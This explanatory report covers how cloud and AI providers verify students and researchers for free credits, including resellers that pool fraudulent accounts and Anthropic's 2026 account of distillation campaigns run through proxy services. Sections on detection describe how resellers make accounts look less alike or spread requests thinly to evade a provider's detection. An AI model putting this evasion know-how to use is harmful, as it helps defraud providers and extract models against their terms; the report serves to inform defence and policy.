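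Students who need cloud credit for a course can get it through AWS Academy. According to AWS, an accredited institution joins first, and its contact then nominates teachers. At the University of Michigan, teachers add students to a lab, where each student gets $100 to spend on a restricted set of services. The teachers can see each student's spending. UC Santa Cruz's *AWS Academy* lists a budget of $50. A teacher usually knows who is in the class, but a ghost student who has registered could still get access.

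Google also checks the teacher first. On the form in Google's *Get Cloud credits for your students*, she provides a faculty directory link, a web page showing that she teaches the course, the email domains her students use and the expected class size. If Google approves the application, it emails her a link to share with her students. According to Google Cloud's *Get and redeem education credits*, students follow the link, confirm a school email address and receive a coupon, worth $50 in Google's example. A graduate who still has a school mailbox would also need the link, but any student in the class could forward it.

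Google Cloud reviews applications for research credits more closely than those for teaching credits. It checks each applicant's identity and academic affiliation and reads the proposal, processing about 150 applications a month. Applicants must also provide billing information, which Google does not require for teaching credits.

Microsoft and AWS did not give fraud as a reason for changing their student programs, and Google's rules do not describe its teacher-first process as a response to abuse. AWS does cite fraud in connection with its credits for new customers, who need no academic affiliation. AWS (2025) began offering them up to $200 in July 2025. AWS used to require a payment method to verify their identity and "prevent abuse of AWS resources". Since introducing a new sign-up process in October 2026, it has not required one from most new customers. AWS says it may still ask for payment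 details and hold $1 for a few days to prevent fraud.

| Offer | Credit | Main requirement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure for Students | $100 a year | School email address and a statement of full-time study | Microsoft |
| AWS credit for new customers | Up to $200 | No current or previous AWS account | AWS |
| Azure for Startups | $1,000, or up to $5,000 after business verification | New customer with a payment card; no application for the first $1,000 | Microsoft |
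| AWS research credit for graduate students | Up to $5,000 | Enrollment and a proposal, which AWS typically reviews for 90 to 120 days | AWS |

Someone without an academic account can therefore get more credit from AWS, or from Microsoft's own startup program, than a verified student gets from Azure for Students. Fraudsters who want computing time have little reason to fake student status while those offers are open to them.

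### Pooled accounts and resold AI access

Resellers put many accounts behind one paid service, which is called pooling. Customers send their questions to the reseller's server, which passes each one to an account with credit left and returns the answer. If the provider closes that account, the server uses another, and the customer may not notice. A reseller with 1,000 accounts of equal credit loses 1% of his supply when ten are closed.

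In 2026 Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising cheap AI access on underground forums and messaging platforms. One charged customers 5% to 15% of the official price per token, depending on the model. Its operators said they pooled accounts that had bonus credit, such as the $100 AWS gives new customers, and routed each request to one of those accounts. They also left a status page exposed, which showed 881 users, 872 of them active.

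The 5% to 15% figure comes from the seller's own advertising. Okta warns that sellers can promise a leading model and supply a cheaper one. They can also make money by collecting and selling their customers' prompts. A low price therefore does not prove that the accounts behind it cost almost nothing.

The operators of a second service, also with fewer than 1,000 users, attributed their prices to startup credits. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credits, and a sample response on the service's website contained an identifier typical of Google's AI platform. When Okta tested the service, the responses did not contain that identifier, so the source of the access is less certain.

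Both of Okta's cases involve new-account and startup credits, not student credits. They are good evidence that pooling works and that people pay for it, but they don't show how many academic accounts end up in such pools. Okta has a commercial interest because it sells tools against fraudulent sign-ups, but the sellers' own descriptions of their business support much of what it reports.

A reseller who pools accounts can withstand losing one, but he still needs them to last. If he sells access at a fraction *p* of the official price and uses *u* dollars of credit before an account closes, that account earns him *p* × *u*. At 10% of the official price, a $100 credit brings in $10 if fully used, but only $2 if the provider closes the account after $20. Academic email accounts have typically been advertised for several dollars each, so a reseller who bought them to claim student credits could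 lose money if the provider acted that quickly.

### Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure

A pool of accounts can also supply training data for another AI model. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using its Claude models this way. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbade this use, and it does not sell access to Claude in China.

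Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, roughly four-fifths of the total, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which one busy programmer could reach, so many of them may have looked ordinary individually.

Anthropic wrote that the companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services that resell access to AI models. These services spread requests across accounts with Anthropic and with cloud platforms that host Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic did not say how many of these accounts were among the 24,000.

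Anthropic said that, as part of its response, it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startup organizations, which it called the pathways "most commonly exploited" for setting up fraudulent accounts. This is the most direct statement from a leading AI developer that fraudsters use an academic route into its models. But Anthropic did not say what share of the fraudulent accounts were educational, or whether the people behind those accounts had used stolen mailboxes, old alumni addresses or forged documents. The statement may also describe fraudulent accounts in general, since Anthropic did not tie it to the 24,000 accounts.

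Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attribution to the three companies. It cited network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's published product plans. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. It competes with all three companies and used the disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

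Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* included no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. China's Commerce Ministry responded to a later accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. The ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation published by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The ministry's reply did not address the February account figures.

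### Detecting and closing accounts after admission

Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at how people used their accounts. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for careful data analysis, sent from hundreds of accounts and aimed at the same narrow ability, suggest that someone is collecting training data, even though one such request would be unremarkable. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic has built software to recognize both kinds of evidence and shares technical details with other AI companies and cloud providers so that they can look for the same groups.

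A reseller can easily replace one closed account in a pool, but these methods let the provider find and close many together if they share a payment card or timing. The reseller can make the accounts look less alike, as Anthropic believes Moonshot did by using hundreds of accounts of several types. The reseller can also send fewer requests from each account, but then needs more accounts for the same amount of work.

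Cloud providers can also act after admitting a user. Microsoft may ask students to document how they use their benefits and may suspend access if it believes they are breaking the rules. It also disables a student's subscription once the $100 credit is spent, which limits the loss from each account even if nobody notices the fraud. AWS can charge standard rates to customers it finds ineligible for a free offer (AWS, 2025), although it will struggle to collect from a customer who used an invented identity. Google may tell an institution how recipients there use their education credits, which could expose the use of a borrowed name if someone at the institution reads the report.

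A provider that can't quickly tell fraudulent accounts from honest ones may suspend both. After GitHub stopped new trials of Copilot Pro in April 2026, it also paused all existing trials, including those of honest users, while it investigated. It offered trial users its free plan or a paid subscription instead.

Outside companies can disrupt the reseller instead of the accounts. Okta reported the first of the two services to Cloudflare, whose network it used. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the service's main website, but by mid-July 2026 had declined to act against a second domain the service used.

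Closing an account stops further use, but the customer keeps the answers already received, just as a recipient of restricted weights keeps the files. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

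The February disclosure and stronger verification did not end the activity. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that in September, Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, a Chinese technology company. That is more than nine times the February total. At the peak, more than 3,500 allegedly fraudulent accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of up to about 850 each. The accounts in the February disclosure had averaged fewer than that over their entire campaigns, so a provider could reduce the number of fraudulent accounts and still lose more answers through the rest.

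## University login, institutional sign-off and identity proofing as stronger checks

A provider can check applicants more carefully before opening accounts, so that it has fewer fraudulent ones to close later. It can have the university's login system report an applicant's role, have a university official vouch for her, or have her prove her identity with a government ID. All three take more work than an email check, and none stops every fraud.

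### University login

A student picks her university on the provider's website, which sends her browser to the university's login page. After she logs in, the university sends her browser back with a signed statement that can include her role and an account identifier. The provider checks the signature against a certificate it already trusts. A valid signature shows that the statement came from the university and that nobody altered it on the way.

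The role often comes with the university's domain attached, so the provider also has to confirm that the domain belongs to the university that sent the statement. Otherwise a rogue login system could send statements about people at another university, according to GÉANT's *Proposals for additional scope checking in eduGAIN* (2026). GÉANT, a European research-network organization, runs eduGAIN, which links national login federations (groups of universities and services that accept the same logins).

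The role is one of eight that Internet2 (2016) lists for the shared eduPersonAffiliation field. AAF's *eduPersonAffiliation* defines these roles for Australia.

| Value | Who it covers in Australia |
|---|---|
| faculty | Academic and research staff |
| student | Undergraduates and postgraduates |
| staff | All staff |
| employee | Other employees, such as contractors |
| member | All of the above, plus people with normal privileges, such as visiting scholars |
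| affiliate | People with a looser connection than a member |
| alum | Graduates |
| library-walk-in | Anyone physically present in the library |

A university can report several affiliations for one person, such as "student" and "staff" for a doctoral student with a teaching job. A provider that accepts only "student" and "faculty" will turn away a graduate whose university reports her only as "alum", even if she still has her student email address.

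The affiliation values are less useful for identifying researchers. REFEDS's *ePSA usage comparison* (2015), from an international group that coordinates login federations, found that federations used "student", "faculty" and "alum" fairly consistently, but differed enough over "staff" and "employee" to admit or refuse the wrong people. A laboratory scientist might therefore be "faculty" at one university and only "staff" at another.

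Under the REFEDS Assurance Framework, a university can add a claim about how current a person's role is. Version 2.0 defines a looser claim, that the role reflects changes in the university's records within 31 days, and a stricter one that allows only one working day (REFEDS, 2023). Both periods start when the university updates its records, which may be well after the student leaves. Some universities let graduates keep the student role until the end of the next semester, and a busy registrar's office may enter a departure late. A university where both happen can still truthfully make the stricter claim.

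Suppose a student graduates at the end of June and her university keeps her role until the end of December. Under the 31-day claim, a provider could still see her as a student at the end of January. If it approved her then for a year, she would have free access for 19 months after graduating. That is much better than an email check, which a graduate with a lifelong mailbox can pass forever. A provider that checked her role at every sign-in would end her access in January.

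The framework also has levels for how well the university has established a person's identity. At "low", the person states her identity without evidence, but the university must check that she is human and can be reached at a contact address. "Medium" requires ID that appears to be genuine and hers. At "high", the university also checks the ID's security features and confirms with a trusted source that the identity exists. A separate level, "local-enterprise", means the university trusts the person's account enough for its own critical systems, such as student records systems.

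A ghost student can pass a login check that requires only a role, but requiring "medium" identity proofing would exclude her if the college had never looked at her ID. The college claims "medium" for each person separately, so if it has checked only some of its students, it can make the claim for just those students. Requiring "medium" would not exclude a straw student who enrolled under his own name.

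The REFEDS framework leaves login strength to other standards, so a provider that needs high assurance should also require a second factor. But this does not stop a student from approving the login prompt for someone else, as some did for the cheating services that Okta investigated. The framework's unique identifier must represent one person, and the university can never reassign it, so a provider can use it to recognize someone who applies twice with different email addresses.

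### How many universities report a role

*eduGAIN Update* (Vaghetti, 2025) reports that eduGAIN had 6,184 identity providers, the systems through which people log in, in 83 federations on December 3, 2025. This figure does not show how many of them would confirm to a software company that a user is a student.

Many universities would probably not send a user's role to a software or cloud provider automatically. According to GÉANT's description of eduGAIN's tests, few identity providers release information just because a service requests it, and administrators in some countries feel legally safer withholding it. A student at such a university can enter her password correctly and still be refused access because the software or cloud provider doesn't receive her role.

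Federations have tried to get universities to release the role by defining three standard categories of service. A university that supports a category releases a fixed set of information, including the role, to every service that qualifies for it. InCommon (2024), the American federation, recommended in a draft guide that all its identity providers support these categories. In March 2026, GÉANT was still discussing such support as a possible requirement for all eduGAIN universities. Until it is required, a provider that relies on university login needs another route for students whose universities withhold the role, and an impostor can try that route too.

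### Institutional sign-off for NIH genomic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) releases controlled-access genomic data on individual people only after an institution vouches for the researcher (NIH, 2026).

The researcher selects datasets, describes her study, and names her collaborators and her institution's IT director. She agrees to terms of use and attests that she will keep the data secure. Her request then goes to the institution's signing official, who can legally bind the institution and typically works in its research-grants office. If the official approves, a committee of federal employees decides whether the study fits the limits on how the data may be used. Approval lasts one year.

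The rules on who may apply exclude most of the people who get through student checks. Under NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025), the researcher must be a permanent employee at roughly the level of a professor or senior scientist, and must directly supervise laboratory staff and trainees. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians cannot apply. A signing official must attest that the researcher belongs to the institution and meets these criteria, and the same person cannot fill both roles on a request. A ghost student is therefore ineligible, and a scientist who has left but can still use her university email would need an official to attest that she still belongs to the institution.

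Students can still use the data under supervision. Under the current NIH agreement, the approved users are the researcher, the key people she names, and the trainees, employees and contractors who work under them on the project. NIH relies on the institution to control who these users are. Collaborators at other institutions need approval from their own signing official. NIH also publishes the researcher's name, institution and project, so a scientist who has been impersonated has a chance to notice.

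The users may use the data only for the approved project. They may not sell the data, pass them to anyone outside the request or try to identify participants. They must report a breach within 24 hours and follow up with a detailed account within three business days. A researcher who changes jobs has to close the project before moving and apply again through her new employer.

To renew, the researcher and the official go through the checks again, and the researcher reports publications, progress and any violations. If the researcher doesn't renew, both sign a statement that every copy has been destroyed. NIH relies heavily on that statement, because most of its repositories let researchers download the data. In one case, a dataset that 49 users had downloaded still included someone who had withdrawn from the study. NIH asked all 49 to destroy their copies and confirmed that they had, according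 to NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018). An impostor would have no reason to cooperate as those users did.

These terms may change. NIH (2025) proposed revising the policy behind them, and it accepted comments until March 18, 2026.

NIH wants its repositories to verify the identities of both the researcher and the signing official, but it allows weaker checks until they can. Repositories can confirm that both people use their institution's email domain, or accept a PDF signed with a digital certificate from the institution. They may also search for the researcher's published papers. The domain check has the usual weakness of an email check, which here affects the official as well as the applicant. *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards* (Jacobs, 2026) lists identity proofing among the requirements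 that NIH scheduled for April 1, 2026, though the interim measures give repositories some leeway.

In April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject new access requests from China, Russia, Iran and three other "countries of concern", after a small number of requests made officials question whether the requests were legitimate or the applicants were who they claimed to be, according to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, GAO. NIH also cited the labor of reviewing these requests. Researchers in those countries had made about 7% of all requests in fiscal 2023, and NIH had approved around 78% of them, about the same rate as for everyone else. The new rule therefore turned away many scientists whom the committees would previously have approved. In April 2025 NIH barred institutions in those countries from access altogether (NIH (2025)).

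### Recorded violations and what the institution risks

By July 1, 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests and identified 38 violations, or about 0.1%, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. Some violations were mistakes by the scientists who submitted data, or errors in NIH's system that gave approved users the wrong files.

GAO reported 40 more confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were failures to cite the NIH database in a publication, which GAO did not consider a security problem. In seven cases researchers went beyond the approved project, and in another seven there was a security breach, such as a compromised server. Unapproved users got access to data in three. None of the listed types involves an impostor obtaining approval. However, NIH learned of these violations from researchers' yearly reports and admissions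 and from whistleblowers, and did not proactively check whether researchers followed its security rules, so a careful impostor would be unlikely to appear in the count.

An institution that vouches for a researcher takes on some of the risk. If the institution breaks the terms, NIH can at any time end the project and suspend or revoke access to all of NIH's controlled genomic datasets. NIH can also take further measures against the institution for repeated violations. A university with many genomics laboratories therefore has a good reason to check before it signs, but it doesn't have that reason when a software company emails a link to a student.

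The penalties have been mild so far. GAO found that NIH committees imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases, such as requiring a plan to fix the problem or suspending access. Nine cases were still under investigation. NIH often did not penalize researchers who reported a violation themselves and corrected it quickly. This encourages honest reporting, but it may also mean that a signing official risks little by making one careless approval.

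NIH estimates that a new request takes the researcher 45 minutes and the official who signs off on it 30 minutes, which is about $67 of their time at the wages it assumes. A renewal takes them 15 and 18 minutes, worth about $30. The estimate leaves out time spent waiting for the committee. Running the whole system, including the part that receives new studies, costs the government $7.5 million a year. Half an hour is enough to look up an employee and read a short proposal, but an official at a large university may never have met the person she is vouching for.

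### Identity proofing and its assurance levels

The US standards agency NIST defines three assurance levels for identity proofing. At level 1, the service checks basic details against a credible source and takes some step to link them to the applicant. Level 2 requires stronger evidence and a more rigorous comparison of that evidence with the applicant, but the applicant can still complete the process remotely. Level 3 adds a session at a physical site with a trained agent, who also collects a biometric, such as a fingerprint or facial image. NIH's eventual target is level 2, and the interim measures apply to repositories still at level 1.

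In April 2025, OpenAI introduced ID checks for organizations that wanted its advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Anthropic followed in April 2026 with checks by Persona for what it called a "small number of cases" (Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*).

Anthropic and OpenAI use similar identity checks. The user photographs an original government ID, such as a passport or driver's license, and may also have to take a live selfie, which the checker compares with the photo on the ID. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out scans, screenshots and digital IDs. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* has much the same exclusions and lets each person verify only one account or organization.

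That limit matters most to resellers, who depend on large numbers of accounts. If every account had needed a different person's ID and face, the largest network Anthropic described in February would have had to find more than 20,000 willing people or get that many false identities past the check. Either would be far harder than collecting email addresses. But an ID check required in only a small number of cases may not affect most of a reseller's accounts.

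### False IDs and sold accounts

A match between a selfie and an ID helps only if the ID is real. For its "medium" level and above, REFEDS requires universities that proof people remotely and without supervision to confirm with a trusted source that the identity exists. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says whether it checks an individual's ID with the government that issued it. If they rely only on the image, a good enough forgery could pass for the same reason a forged transcript can.

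Neither company gives an error rate for its check, and one cannot be calculated from the Entrust and Veriff figures. The clearest failures were at San Diego's colleges, where staff found applicants who had passed an ID check but still looked fraudulent.

People can also pass an ID check honestly and then hand over the account. The check only shows who was in front of the camera that day, so it can't detect someone else using the account a week later. There is little evidence of how often this happens at AI companies. Okta reported no resale services that sold accounts with a completed ID check. One seller offered Okta a newly created account on an AI video service for $40, but the offer was a scam.

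A provider can make an account harder to pass on by tying the login to a device, though someone could still lend a hardware security key along with the account. Okta recommends passkeys, which replace a password with a secret stored on the user's phone, computer or security key. Okta, which sells passkey logins, had not seen passkeys used in any fraudulent sign-up campaign it tracked, but it concedes that they will not stop a determined person from opening an account. OpenAI considers hardware security keys as well as identity verification when individuals seek access to Daybreak, its program for cybersecurity work (OpenAI).

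ID checks also turn away honest people, such as applicants who have no current passport or live somewhere that issues only digital IDs. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a help form. OpenAI's staff cannot override a refusal, though rejected users keep their existing access.

### What an ID does not show

A passport does not name the holder's university, so a former student passes an ID check as easily as a current one, and so does an engineer at a rival AI company who applies under her own name. Anthropic and OpenAI don't accept student cards or employee badges because governments do not issue them. They verify organizations separately, using details such as the legal name and registration number, and OpenAI may also ask for evidence that the applicant is authorized to complete the process. These checks can establish that an institution exists and that someone may act for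 it, but they are not designed to show that a postdoctoral researcher works there.

OpenAI asks organizations joining Daybreak for professional details as well as identification, and says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

A provider can combine these checks to cover the gaps in each. REFEDS's Espresso bundle of claims requires the "high" identity level and, if the university reports a role, the 31-day claim. A provider that asked for Espresso, a role and a second factor could learn who applicants are and what they do at the university from a single login, but it would have to turn away everyone whose university cannot make those claims. NIH plans a similar combination for its repositories, with level 2 proofing, a two-factor login and the GA4GH visas that record affiliation and researcher status.

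The first table below treats each check as the only one in use. The sign-off column follows NIH's rules, so a program that let students apply would stop fewer of these frauds.

| Fraud | Email check | Document review | Records lookup | University login | Institutional sign-off | Identity proofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate with a working mailbox | Accepts | Stops if it requires a current date | Stops once the record changes | Stops once the role changes | Stops if the official checks | Accepts |
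| Ghost student | Accepts | Accepts genuine college papers | Accepts | Accepts unless it requires proofed identity | Stops, since students cannot apply | Stops if it detects the false identity |
| Stolen account | Accepts | Stops a thief who has no papers | Stops a thief who lacks the owner's details | Accepts if there is no second factor | Stops unless the thief deceives the official | Stops if the names must match |
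| Login lent by a student | Accepts | Accepts if the student also lends papers | Accepts if the student shares her details | Accepts | Stops, since students cannot apply | Accepts if the student completes it herself |
| Forged enrollment document | Does not use one | Accepts a good forgery | Stops | Stops | Stops if the official checks | Does not use one |
| Eligible person who breaks the terms | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, but the institution shares the risk | Accepts, but the provider can trace the person |

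The costs are harder to compare, because few providers publish them.

| Check | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Email check | Keeping the domain list current | Almost none |
| Document review | Software or a reviewer for each upload | 20 minutes promised by SheerID; up to 48 hours for Google's manual reviews |
| Records lookup | Payment to a data holder, such as the National Student Clearinghouse | Little for the applicant, but some schools update their data monthly |
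| University login | Connecting to federations and arranging for universities to release roles | One sign-in; the role may lag the university's records by up to 31 days under the looser REFEDS claim |
| Institutional sign-off | About $67 of staff time per new request, by NIH's estimates, plus the cost of running the system | 75 minutes of work, plus the wait for the official and the committee |
| Identity proofing | A vendor's service; the applicant needs a government ID and a camera | Typically under five minutes, according to Anthropic |

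## What the reported fraud rates measure

To choose among these checks, a provider needs to know how many ineligible applicants each one lets through. Published fraud rates seldom give that number, because people use "fraud rate" for at least four different quantities.

The suspected share is the percentage of all applicants that staff or software flag as probably ineligible. The caught share is the percentage of all applicants that the program stops for that reason. The false acceptance rate is the percentage of ineligible applicants who get in. The ineligible share of admitted users is the percentage of people already in the program who do not qualify. These four rates can differ widely. For example, a program that nobody tries to cheat has a caught share of zero, even if its check would admit anyone.

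| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| California colleges, 2021 and January 2024: about 20% and 25% | Suspected share |
| Los Rios district, early 2025 and spring 2026: 64% and 12% | Suspected share, after the state's filter |
| California colleges, 2024: about 34% | Caught share |
| Pierce College, one week in 2022: 36% of new student IDs | Ineligible share of admitted users, by one professor's estimate |
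| Veriff, 2025: 4.18% of identity checks | Suspected share, not limited to students |
| NIH, up to July 2018: 0.1% of approved requests | Known violations, which eligible researchers can also commit |
| Anthropic, February 2026: about 24,000 accounts | A count of detected accounts, with no total to divide it by |

All of these figures leave out fraud that nobody noticed, and none is a false acceptance rate. CalMatters wrote that colleges have no way to identify the fraud if a scammer is truly successful. Better detection also raises the shares reported as suspected or caught. Chris Ferguson, a finance executive at California's Chancellor's Office, told CalMatters in 2025 that colleges had probably gotten better at spotting fraud, which may have inflated the numbers they reported.

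The Chancellor's Office said it had blocked 31% of applications in 2024, a little below the figure in the table, and that only a tiny fraction of fake students got through. But RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2025) reported that 24 of the 40 students in one of Kim Rich's classes at Pierce College that spring were fake. Rich also made the 36% estimate. Both claims could be true if fake students are concentrated in a few courses, but the office can count only those that someone eventually identifies.

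### From applicants to admitted users

The ineligible share of admitted users depends on who applies as well as on how good the check is. Let *f* be the ineligible share of applicants, *a* the false acceptance rate, and *b* the share of eligible applicants whom the check accepts. Ineligible people who get in then make up *fa* of all applicants, and eligible people who get in make up (1 − *f*)*b*. The ineligible share of admitted users is

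*fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*)

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 34% of them (*f*) are ineligible. If the check admits 90% (*b*) of the 660 eligible applicants, 594 of them get in. If it also admits 5% (*a*) of the 340 ineligible applicants, 17 of them get in and make up about 2.8% of the 611 people admitted. If *a* is 20% instead, 68 ineligible applicants get in and make up about 10.3% of the 662 people admitted.

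The values of *a* and *b* are assumptions. The 34% comes from California's college applications, where many fake applicants sought financial aid, so a software program could have a very different *f*. The 34% is also only the share that the colleges flagged as fake. The true share would be higher if they missed many fakes and lower if they flagged many real students.

A program's refusal rate is a poor measure of how well its check works. In the example with a 20% false acceptance rate, the check refuses 272 ineligible applicants and 66 eligible ones. If the company called every refusal fraud, it would report a fraud rate of 34%. This matches the true share of ineligible applicants only because the number it wrongly accepted (68) nearly equals the number of eligible applicants it wrongly refused (66).

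The ineligible share of admitted users can also change while the check stays the same. Suppose a check admits 5% of ineligible applicants (*a*) and 90% of eligible ones (*b*). If 64% of applicants are ineligible, as Los Rios suspected in early 2025, about 9% of admitted users will be ineligible. If 12% of applicants are ineligible, the figure falls below 1%. A provider with a smaller share of ineligible users may therefore have a better check or may just attract fewer ineligible applicants.

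SheerID describes a clothing company that advertised a 25% student discount on social media and got responses from 35,000 shoppers within a day. SheerID verified 14,000 as current students and counted the other 21,000, or 60%, as not attending college. If SheerID accepted 90% of the real students and nobody else, about 1,560 of those 21,000 were also students. Many of the others may have clicked on the advertisement without intending to deceive anyone.

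### Test applications

The most direct way to measure false acceptance is to submit applications known to be ineligible and count how many pass. The provider has to authorize the test, unless the tester has legal authority of its own, as some government auditors do. No software maker, cloud provider or verification vendor appears to have published results from such a test of a student check.

The closest measurement comes from colleges. For GAO's *For-Profit Schools* (2011), investigators invented students and tried to enroll them in online programs at 15 for-profit colleges. As proof of high-school graduation, they supplied a fictitious diploma from either a home school or a closed school. Twelve colleges enrolled the student, two refused, and one let the student start but withdrew its acceptance after a week because the high school lacked accreditation. Ten of the 12 enrolled students received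 federal aid.

That is a false acceptance rate of 80% for this kind of applicant, but the estimate is rough. GAO tested each college once, and warned that its results do not apply to other colleges and that some of the 15 might have recognized its students. The sample consisted of the five largest for-profit colleges, one that GAO had received allegations about, and nine that it selected systematically. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Colleges have also changed their checks since then.

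GAO has more recent results from the federal health insurance marketplace, where the government subsidizes coverage for eligible people. Bagdoyan (2025), in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, told Congress that GAO had applied for coverage for four invented people in October 2024, using Social Security numbers that had never been issued. The marketplace approved all four, although it requested documents for some of them and GAO sent none. GAO then applied for 2025 coverage for 20 invented people, including the original four, and 18 still had coverage in September 2025. The marketplace could automatically check applications against government records, but failure to find a match evidently didn't prevent coverage.

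These results show how badly a check can fail, but they do not give a value of *a* for student software, and they cover only the types of fraud that GAO tried. The overall rate for an email check, for example, depends on the share of ineligible applicants who are graduates whose academic email still works. If 30% are and the rest have no academic address, *a* is about 30%. It will rise if more such graduates hear about the offer, even though the check has not changed.

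In a SheerID survey, 58% of former college students kept a .edu address indefinitely "in some form", which suggests that this group is large. If every ineligible applicant were a former student and the email check accepted all of those addresses, *a* would be 58%. With *f* and *b* as before, about a quarter of admitted users would be ineligible. But some of those addresses may be on alumni subdomains that a good domain list would reject.

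A useful test would therefore report a separate rate for each type of fraud and weight the rates by how common each type is. It would also need many attempts. If 20 test applications all fail, the actual false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require identity-proofing services to monitor how well their fraud checks work and recommend that they periodically have independent testers try to defeat those checks. NIST warns that effectiveness varies, perhaps most importantly with the applicant population, which is another reason not to apply one program's error rate to another.

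### Rechecking people who got in

A provider can also check existing users against better records. This measures the share of admitted users who are ineligible, including those whose fraud the original check missed.

GAO used both methods on Lifeline, a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) program that discounts phone and internet service for low-income households. Bagdoyan (2017), in *Additional Action Needed to Address Significant Risks in FCC's Lifeline Program*, reported that GAO submitted 21 applications with false information and fabricated documents. The applications went to 19 phone companies, 12 of which approved the discount, according to Fortune (2017). GAO also compared 3.5 million subscribers with the records of benefit programs such as Medicaid. It could not confirm that about 1.2 million of them, or 36%, were enrolled in the program named on their application.

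The test result is close to a false acceptance rate, while the 36% concerns people already admitted, who were not necessarily all ineligible. Free Press, in *GAO's Lifeline Report Highlights Importance of Ongoing Program Reforms*, objected that GAO had only been unable to verify them. Some could have qualified through low income without belonging to any benefit program. A software company checking its student users against enrollment records would have the same difficulty with students whose names differ between records or whose schools do not report to the database.

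The FCC's inspector general detected ineligible users without matching individual records. During the pandemic, the FCC subsidized internet service for households with a child at certain high-poverty schools, and applicants picked the school from a list. The inspector general's *Advisory Regarding Fraudulent EBB Enrollments Based On USDA National School Lunch Program* (2021) compared the number of subsidized households naming each school with the school's enrollment. In Florida, 1,884 households named a school with no more than 200 students. If each student belonged to one household, at least 1,684 of those claims, or 89%, were false.

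The inspector general chose that school as one of the worst cases, so the 89% can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole program. Comparing claims with enrollment also misses a lot of fraud. If 2,000 people falsely claimed to attend a university with 50,000 students, a software company wouldn't detect them by comparing its student accounts with the university's enrollment. Location can help identify false claims. One Alaska school had ten students and 68 subsidized households, more than 60 of which were in New York. Distance would be much weaker evidence for a university with many online students.

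A random audit avoids looking only where fraud is obvious. The provider selects admitted users at random and asks each one for stronger evidence, such as confirmation from the university. Suppose it selects 400 users, of whom 300 prove they are eligible, 12 turn out to be ineligible and 88 never answer. The ineligible share of the sample is then between 3% and 25%. The provider should report the whole range, because impostors and busy students both have good reason not to answer.

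To calculate the false acceptance rate, the provider would also have to audit a random sample of the people it refused. It could then estimate how many ineligible applicants it had stopped as well as how many it had admitted. It could also use the second audit to estimate how many real students it had turned away.

The California State Auditor plans to compare its count of fictitious students with total enrollment, which would give the statewide share of admitted students who are ineligible. That share will be too low if the auditors count only those that colleges have already found.

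### Why a discount program may tolerate fraud

A company that offers student discounts may lose more by trying to stop every impostor than by admitting some. McKenzie makes this argument about stolen credit cards in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*. He writes that a business should not aim for zero fraud, any more than it should aim for zero spending on marketing, because measures that stop thieves also put off customers. For example, removing a field from a checkout form almost always increases the share of shoppers who complete a purchase.

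The best level of fraud depends on what the company sells. McKenzie points out that software and streaming companies often keep more than 90% of their revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. They can accept far more fraud than a company selling game consoles, which loses an expensive item with each fraudulent purchase.

Student software has the same advantage, and the provider can limit each loss further. A JetBrains license expires after a year, Microsoft's student credit is limited to $100, and either company can close an account early. An impostor who would never have paid for a code editor costs JetBrains very little, but a student it wrongly refuses may learn a competitor's editor and keep using it at work.

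Suppose the program with 1,000 applicants and a 20% false acceptance rate adds a document upload, which cuts false acceptance to 5% but lowers the acceptance rate of eligible students from 90% to 85%. The program now stops 51 more impostors and loses 33 more students. If each impostor costs $10 and each student is worth $100 in later business, the upload saves $510 and costs $3,300, before the company pays for reviewing documents. If each impostor would have spent $100 in cloud credit, the upload saves $5,100 and is worth adding as long as reviews cost less than $1.80 per applicant. These amounts are invented, but they show why a cloud provider might want a stricter check than a company that makes code editors.

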